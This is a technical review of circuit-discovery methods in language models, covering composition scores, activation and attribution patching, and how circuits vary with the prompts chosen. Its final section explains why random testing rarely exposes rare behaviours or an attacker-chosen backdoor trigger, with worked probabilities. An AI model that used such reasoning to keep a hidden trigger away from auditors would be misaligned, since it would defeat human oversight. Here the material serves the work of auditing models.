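Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the measure against the heads known from the IOI task. They added more Previous Token and Induction Heads to the published labels, bringing the total to 36 labelled heads out of 144. They then ranked all 9,504 head pairs by similarity and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out labelled heads. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking should score roughly 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have labels.

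| Link | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Output to key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Output to value | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

On average, the plain composition score did little better than guessing, which fits the noise Merullo and colleagues saw. The projection kernel was clearly better, except for links to value matrices, where two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity beat it, scoring 0.409 and 0.428. The projection kernel also beat the composition score on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

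The test scores a measure on finding heads that belong to the circuit, which is easier than finding the correct links between them. Some links did match the published circuit. The S-Inhibition Head 8.10 scored high with a Name Mover Head and two of its backups, and Previous Token Heads, including 4.11, scored high with Induction Heads. Merullo and colleagues had found no outlier for the second kind of link, possibly because it spreads over many directions, so that no single component stands out. But other links in the published circuit were missing even from the 30 highest scores of each type. For example, the output matrices of Duplicate Token Heads overlapped little with the key matrix of the S-Inhibition Head.

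Head 4.7 also stood out in the kernel because it had strong links to many heads before and after it. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed from this that the head attends to its own position and passes on the information there. They ran the model and confirmed that the head attends mostly to its own position. It is less clear whether the head is necessary, because the residual stream carries the same information forward.

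### Grouping neurons by their weights

A list of strong pairs isn't yet a circuit, because someone still has to decide which pairs belong together. Researchers had tried to automate this step on image classifiers before they scored links in transformers. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned each classifier into a graph with neurons as nodes. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. They judged a division of the neurons into groups X₁, ..., Xₖ by its normalized cut,

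n-cut = Σᵢ (total strength of edges leaving Xᵢ) / (volume of Xᵢ),

where the volume adds up the strengths of all edges at each neuron in the group. Suppose that two neurons a₁ and a₂ feed two others, b₁ and b₂. The weights from a₁ to b₁ and from a₂ to b₂ are 3, and the two crossing weights are 1. Grouping a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ leaves edges of total strength 2 leaving each group, and each group has a volume of 8, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If all four weights were 2, the same division would have an n-cut of 1.

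No known fast method finds the best division of a large graph, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in every eigenvector, which gives it k coordinates, and tightly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar coordinates.

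To test whether a low n-cut reflects how the weights are arranged, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. Six large ImageNet classifiers were easier to divide into clusters than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Among smaller networks, training with dropout, which switches off random neurons, made fully connected networks more clusterable, but many convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

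The structure seems to come from learning. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, networks that memorized random labels became more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while networks that failed to memorize them mostly did not. But the groups were far from separate. With four groups, networks trained on real images had average n-cuts between about 1.7 and 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks. Four disconnected parts would have an n-cut of zero.

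This graph discards the sign of each weight, so a neuron that excites another looks the same as one that suppresses it. In a ReLU network, rescaling a neuron's input and output weights in a way that preserves the network's function still changes the graph's edges, and possibly the groups.

### What happened when researchers removed the groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups perform functions. They split each group by layer, removed the neurons in one part, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Unusually many parts were highly important, but the average part often wasn't. Removing the average part reduced accuracy less than removing a random set in a network trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, but more in the larger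 VGG-16, trained on ImageNet.

Hod and colleagues also generated images to excite all the neurons in a group at once. In most of the networks, this worked better for the groups than for random sets of neurons, which suggests that neurons in a group respond to related features. But removing a group rarely harmed performance on particular image classes more than removing a random set did. The groups may perform steps that many classes need, such as detecting a texture. They present the method as a way to screen for sets of neurons worth examining, since it can't identify what a group does.

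In the same tests, groups formed from correlated activations showed no clear overall difference in quality from groups formed from weights. That is encouraging for static analysis, though there were exceptions, such as the CIFAR-10 network, where the activation-based groups did much better in the image test. The tests used either ordinary images or images made to excite the groups, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights are better at finding neurons that ordinary data leaves inactive.

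### Communities in language models

Clustering a transformer requires a different graph, because the residual stream connects components in distant layers. Wang used composition scores as edges and grouped GPT-2's heads into communities. One community contained all five Induction Heads and two of the three Name Mover Heads. Removing it destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, but a large loss was expected because Induction Heads do this copying. The grouping is more informative, because it placed the Induction Heads together using only the weights.

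Wang also combined the scores of all heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting this subspace destroyed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than the IOI recovery, because the procedure did not start from a known component and worked in several models. It shows that copying needs these two directions, though other abilities may need them too. However, researchers already understood the behaviour being tested. For an unknown function, they could still find communities from the map, but it would not show which input to test them on.

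*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) builds similar communities from data. The procedure records attention patterns on 2,000 texts of 256 tokens each, groups heads that are active together, and predicts what damage removing them will do. It then compares the actual damage with that from removing five matched sets of random heads, though five sets give only a rough idea of how much the damage varies by chance. Such controls also matter for static communities, because removing enough heads will harm almost any behaviour.

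Some graphs that look like maps of how a model's weights connect get their edges from data. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied three models of the Llama family, treating each weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one layer, as a module. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets require. For each dataset, they pruned the model and recorded what share of each module's weights survived and how much the accuracy changed. They combined the two sets of results to get a link between each skill and each module. Two modules have a strong link to each other if they serve the same skills, whether or not one reads what the other writes.

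The resulting communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not group into standard cognitive categories such as memory or language. Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned only the modules of a community associated with the relevant skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning the same number of random modules, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all modules worked best. These communities are therefore weak evidence that a skill has a location in the model. They also can't include a skill that none of the 174 datasets tests, whereas composition scores cover every pair of heads, including pairs that no test has activated.

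## How do activation patching and attribution locate a function?

Activation patching measures how much a link matters when the model performs a task, which composition scores can't show. It changes one activation while the model runs and records the effect on the output.

### Swapping one activation

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the procedure with the IOI task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right answer becomes "John". The metric is again the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A researcher then takes these steps:

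1. Run the model on the clean prompt, and save the metric and all activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the metric.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single head, with its clean value. Every later layer recomputes its output from the altered stream.
4. Compare the new metric with its values in the first two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component of interest.

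To compare tasks, researchers usually normalize the result:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the metric is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, the effect is 0.5. Nanda points out that a patch that broke the model, so that it no longer preferred either name, would also give a metric of 0 and an effect of 0.5. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replace the second "John" with a third name instead. The model then gives "John" and "Mary" about equal probability before the patch, so breaking it produces an effect near 0.

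Because the two prompts differ in only one word, comparing them doesn't pick out circuits that behave the same way on both, such as those that recognize English or predict that a name comes next. The choice of contrast therefore determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that track the language. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corruption could also lead to quite different results.

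Nanda also patched the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time. In early layers, only patches at the position of the second "John", the one word that differs between the prompts, restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, which is consistent with the S-Inhibition Heads found in those layers. This shows where the information is, but not whether the heads move the name itself or a signal that the name is a repeat.

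### Noising, denoising and paths

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, using as an example an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" in response to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random words.

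Noising the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A late component can therefore get a perfect denoising score even when earlier components did the computation. When components are redundant, denoising finds each of them, but noising them one at a time finds none.

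Patching a component's output affects everything after it. To test a single edge, researchers use path patching, which sends the swapped value to one later component while the others receive the original. If patching head A and patching head B both change the output, A may act only through B, or it may write to the output directly while B amplifies the signal. Patching the heads doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers patch the direct path from A to the output.

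The same idea makes it possible to test a whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and give each node v the input

Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ · zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) · z′ᵤ ],

where zᵤ is the output of node u in the current run, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The circuit is faithful if the normalized score stays close to 1 even though every other edge carries corrupted values.

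### Replacing the experiment with a gradient

Exact patching is slow because every patch needs its own run. With heads and MLP layers as nodes, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which Nanda calculates would be about 30,000 times faster in this case. For an activation a and a metric m, the estimate is

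(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. This is the distance the activation moves, multiplied by the slope at the starting point. For an edge, the method multiplies the change in the earlier node's output by the gradient at the later node's input.

Gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect are accurate for small changes to an activation but can be inaccurate for large ones. On the IOI task, Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of attention heads and most layers. They were poor for the full residual stream and for the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 small works much like an extension of the word embeddings.

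The estimate can fail for a function as simple as f(a) = ReLU(a − 1), for example when a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | f(3) − f(0) | 2 |
| Gradient at a = 0 | 3 × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at a = 3 | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Average gradient from 0 to 3 | 3 × 2/3 | 2 |

The function is flat at 0, so the gradient there gives an estimated change of 0. The slope at 3 is 1, and extending it back to 0 gives an estimate of 3, which is larger than the true change of 2. Along the path from 0 to 3, the slope is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so it averages 2/3. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of 2.

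Averaging gradients along a path is known as integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues combined it with edge attribution patching (EAP) to make EAP-IG. Their method mixes the embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ at mixture k.

Here L is the loss, zᵥ is the input of v, and m is the number of mixtures, usually five. With so few points, the average is rough. In the example above, the slope at the points 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 averages 0.8, so the estimate is 2.4 instead of 2. The mixtures also don't correspond to any real text, so the model may behave unusually on them.

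Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP, and more faithful on many tasks. Both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but a circuit with high overlap can still lack a few essential edges. Circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes better than either, but exact patching tests one edge at a time and can miss edges that matter only in combination.

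Integrated gradients can't solve the coverage problem from the two-unit network, where unit 1 activates only when x₁ exceeds 10. If x₁ is 0.2 in one prompt and 0.9 in the other, the gradient is zero along the whole path between them. The average gradient becomes informative only if one of the prompts has x₁ above 10.

### How wrong are the estimates?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the network downstream of the patch. If the activation changes by δ, the leading part of the error is

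½ · δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. It measures how quickly the slope changes. One might expect a neuron's own activation function to cause most of this curvature, but the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

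Their correction adds ½ · δᵀHδ to the estimate, which takes two backward passes and doesn't require computing the full H. For the metric m(a) = a², with a going from 1 to 3, the gradient predicts a change of 2 × 2 = 4. The correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, for a total of 8, the exact change. It adds nothing on the ReLU example, because the function has no curvature at 0. A multi-step version divides the path into equal parts and applies the correction to each. With five steps, it estimates 1.8 for the ReLU example, close to the true change of 2.

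To evaluate the correction, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest exact patching effects in each test. They measured the average error on these five as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of their results for attention heads and other components:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
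| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction nearly eliminates the error on some tasks but barely reduces it on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the activations change so much that the one-step version overshoots and more than doubles the error. Applying integrated gradients to each head separately is about as accurate as the five-step correction, but would take around 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model.

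These errors can change which heads make it into a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small ranked 7th on the IOI task by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but in the published circuit it is a Previous Token Head.)

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. It is 1 in the a² example, where the error is as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than which to discard.

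Measuring a few effects exactly can also reduce the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They measured a sample of neurons exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur across prompts, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. Learning each head's typical error from separate prompts cut the error in estimated average effects on factual completion by 75–79%.

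### Exact patching gives two answers

All these corrections treat exact patching as the truth, but noising and denoising can rank the same components differently. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why. Write Y(r, c) for the metric when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the component has its value from prompt c, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

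denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0),
noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0).

The denoising effect is the pure indirect effect, which passes through the component while everything else stays corrupted. The noising effect equals the pure effect plus an interaction term,

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0),

which measures how far the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If the component and the rest each supply a signal of 0 or 1, three simple ways of combining them give:

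| How the output depends on the signals | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a transformer, the residual stream always carries information around the component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output, so interaction is hard to avoid. The size of the interaction is limited by how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, how much the rest of the stream differs, and how curved the later computation is.

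Similar prompts therefore produce similar rankings. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads both ways and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small it was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. For IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it contained three different names. In GPT-2 medium the correlation was only 0.15 for the three-name version, and in GPT-2 XL it was 0.10 for a task about comparing years.

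Benchmarks can fail to reveal this disagreement. Some use small transformers whose weights are compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was effectively zero for every component, so a method can do well on them without being tested on interactions.

Each ranking misses different heads in the IOI circuit. Name Mover Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect, +2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 reduces its noising effect to +0.294, so it ranks 12th by noising. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by noising. Noising, the more common choice, therefore undervalues heads whose function other heads can also perform.

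Removing the interaction term doesn't correct the ranking. The circuit's nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by pure effect, in 19th place. These heads supply information to later heads, so restoring one has little effect while the rest of the model is still processing a sentence without a repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding about the component, since its sign helps distinguish heads that other heads can replace from heads that depend on other heads.

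Interactions between groups of heads are harder to detect because they don't appear in any single-head score. Replacing the activations of all 26 circuit heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when the circuit's activations are corrupted.

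### Direct attribution in reward models

"Attribution" can also mean direct attribution, which is simpler than attribution patching. The final residual stream is the sum of every component's output, so one can measure each component's direct contribution by projecting its output onto the direction that the model reads out. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied this method to two reward models, which score answers and so provide the training signal for chat models. A reward model outputs a single number, and the contributions add up to it exactly, up to a constant.

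Nadaf compared these contributions with noising effects, swapping activations between a preferred and a rejected answer. Each model has 64 components, one attention and one MLP layer in each of 32 layers. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings were:

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

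On the helpfulness example, direct attribution ranked Skywork's last three MLP layers highest (contributions of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). Patching ranked the first two MLP layers highest (effects of 30.31 and 11.53) and found almost no effect for the late layers. Nadaf attributes the difference to redundancy, since other paths can compensate for a missing late layer but not for damage at the start.

Part of the gap also follows from the definitions, because direct attribution counts only what a component writes straight to the output, and an early layer acts mostly through the layers after it. The effect of 30.31 is suspicious because the average difference in score between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers was only 6.4. Swapping the first MLP layer between two different texts probably disrupts the model's reading of the words, which would make the effect a poor measure of where the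 preference arises. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. The results are a good reason not to treat direct contributions as causal effects, but they don't establish that patching gave the better ranking.

### A spectrum that needs data

Singular value decomposition works on any matrix, so it can be applied to a model's responses to inputs as well as to its weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it to responses in *Beyond Patching*, with a method called Spectral Circuit Analysis. They write five paraphrases of each of 100 task examples and compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the weights for each paraphrase. They average each example's gradients, which reduces the influence of wording, and stack the 100 averages into the matrix that they decompose.

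They then split this matrix into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP matrices of each layer, and decompose each block into singular directions. They keep the leading directions that account for 95% of the squared singular values. To score a head, they multiply how consistently the gradients in its block point the same way by the share of the leading directions that lies in the head's own weights.

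The ranking doesn't need corrupted prompts, but it is still data-dependent. In the two-unit network, all of unit 1's weights have a gradient of zero on ordinary inputs, so the ranking would miss that unit unless a paraphrase happened to push x₁ above 10.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the ten heads that Spectral Circuit Analysis ranked highest all belonged to the published circuit, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Over the full ranking, Spectral Circuit Analysis had a mean average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve, as in the test of the projection kernel) of 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for EAP and its variants and about 0.18 for chance. It ranked the Name Movers higher than EAP-IG did (average position 2.3, compared with 6.3), but fell behind between positions 15 and 50, where the EAP methods found more Induction and Duplicate Token Heads.

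This score measures agreement with the list of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues compiled largely through interventions on activations. Exact denoising with the three-name prompts also leaves most of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads out of its top 26, so it would lose points on the same heads. We therefore can't tell from a lower score alone whether a method is faulty or measures a different kind of importance.

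## How much does the answer depend on the inputs chosen?

Every data-dependent method needs a set of prompts, and different prompts may produce different circuits. Researchers often measure how much two circuits overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 10-edge circuits that share 5 edges score 5/15, or 0.33.

### Resampling the same task

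Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and comparing years. They repeated the search on many versions of each dataset and computed the average overlap between the resulting circuits:

| Change to the prompts | All models and tasks | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, tuned Llama |
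|---|---|---|---|
| Same examples, resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Oddly, resampling old examples changed the circuits more than using new ones did. The resampled circuits also worked much worse. On IOI in the untuned Llama, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the conditions probably differed in other ways. The 0.561 figure therefore partly reflects searches that never found a working circuit.

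Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should average above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings to count as stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their resampling results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement met this standard, with a score of 1.00.

The method's settings can matter even more than the sample. On the year task in the tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. The versions differed in how they combined scores across examples and in what they substituted for a removed edge. The two circuits shared only 3 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet their error rates were 19% and 20%.

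Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects in GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They also varied many settings at once on the year task in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The edge from head 8.3 to the query of head 9.9 was among the most common, appearing in 80% of the circuits. The same edge had the highest composition score in "Talking Heads" but almost no effect on the IOI task. An analyst who tested it only on IOI would have dismissed it, although it seems to matter for comparing years.

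Better estimates can reduce the variation due to sampling. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a method called CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves from one prompt to the other in small steps, but it multiplies each gradient by the activation's change in that step instead of its average change per step. Suppose the output is s·a. In the first of two steps, s falls from 5 to 1 while a stays at 0. In the second, s stays at 1 and a rises to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 2. The gradient with respect to a is 5 at the start of the first step and 1 at the start of the second, so EAP-IG gives a score of 2 × (5 + 1)/2 = 6. CEAP gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, which matches the change in output. Across samples of 1,000 prompts with the same template, the circuits CEAP found overlapped with one another at least as much as those EAP-IG found.

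### Changing the sentence template

CEAP can't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues located a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs made the model favour singular ones when they patched it in on a different prompt. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

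This result seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. One possible explanation is that averaging scores over a whole dataset produces a similar mixture of circuits each time, even if individual prompts use quite different ones.

### Which directions a head uses

A head can also respond to different signals on different inputs. If uₖ, vₖ and σₖ are the singular vectors and values of its QK matrix, its attention score between positions i and j is

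Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) · σₖ · (vₖ · xⱼ).

The weights fix the directions and their strengths, but the residual streams xᵢ and xⱼ determine which terms are large. As in the earlier example with singular values 3 and 1, a weaker direction can contribute more than a stronger one, and which contributes more can change from prompt to prompt. A composition score can't reflect these changes.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split attention scores this way on 256 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. For each score, they discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. The signal typically used 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often just 2 or 3. Previous Token Head 4.11 mainly used one, while Duplicate Token Head 3.0 used many, presumably because it has to compare whole tokens. When these heads put no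 more than half their attention on any one token, they used a completely different set of directions. Static analysis can list all 64 directions but can't determine which ones a head will use on a given prompt.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small form two clusters according to which name comes first, while those in Pythia-160M group by the wording of the sentence. Name Mover Head 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 clusters but receives markedly different signals in each. When "Mary" comes second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store", four earlier heads mark the name as the second item of a pair, whereas when "Mary" comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the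 signals, so they are only suggestive, but they show how two prompts could share a component and use it differently.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Conversely, circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target. The researchers drew words from four bands, grouped by their frequency in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. With three samples per condition for each model, this gave 75 circuits.

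They located the circuits with ACDC, a method that removes an edge whenever replacing its activation with a corrupted value barely changes the output. They compared circuits from the same band and from different bands, and measured how far edges found in only one condition helped the others:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit to other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
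| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from separate samples of the same band, so most of the differences between circuits are unrelated to word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested how much the edges specific to one condition helped when added to the core of edges found in all five. These edges helped the other conditions almost as much as their own, whereas specialized edges should have mainly helped their own. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three samples.

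The strict core is only part of the mechanism, since alone it retained 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding edges found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. A likely explanation is that the models have several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

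Whether researchers notice this depends partly on how they evaluate the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the selected connections, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core's accuracy was about 0.12 at edge level and 0.85 higher at source level. Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by whole heads, so its 87% score likewise doesn't show that the connections they described are sufficient.

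To check whether these tests could miss real specialization, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms. They could still miss differences between token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions together.

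In these circuits, some heads attend from the last position to the answer, as Induction Heads do. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that these heads have stronger K-composition with earlier Previous Token Heads than other heads in the same layers do. This connection is in the weights, so it doesn't depend on which word band the researchers sampled, but they had to run the model to identify the heads.

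These findings mean that low overlap is weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different templates. They don't rule out such differences, since the copying task kept the form of the prompt fixed. A stronger test, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues did not do, would run the circuit found with one name order on sentences with the other.

### Text unlike the test set

A circuit that works on one kind of prompt can work less well on a slightly different one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the IOI circuit on sentences that mention the indirect object two or three times, and found it less faithful to the full model. Within the isolated circuit, most heads' attention shifted by no more than 0.05 compared with ordinary IOI sentences. In the full model, attention shifted more in several of the same heads, especially the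 Name Mover Heads. Components outside the published circuit therefore seem to influence these heads on the new sentences.

In a November LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a broader objection to claims that single neurons are readable. The post argues that an explanation is useful only if it predicts behaviour in new situations, so the choice of test texts matters a great deal. It proposes that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, and random patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the explanations fail on such texts. But an auditor looking for unseen behaviour is concerned with these texts,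 and good results on familiar ones offer little reassurance.

### How many random inputs are enough?

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n independent random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears on one input in a million:

| Random inputs tested | Probability of missing it every time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
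| 3 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once needs about three million inputs, or roughly 3/p for a behaviour with probability p. Behaviours this rare matter in practice because, as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out, widely used models could produce them thousands of times per day. The formula assumes independent inputs from the same distribution as real use. A hundred thousand sentences from 15 templates, as in the IOI experiments, cover far less than a hundred thousand independent inputs would.

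A trigger chosen by an attacker is harder to find by testing, because the attacker can pick a phrase that ordinary users almost never write. Suppose a backdoor requires three particular tokens at the start of the prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a random string begins with them about once in 127 trillion tries, so a 95% chance of finding the trigger would require about 380 trillion random tests. Sampling real conversations may not help, since the phrase might not occur in any of them. Three million tests that never set off the backdoor would show that random users rarely trigger it, but the attacker can trigger it every time.

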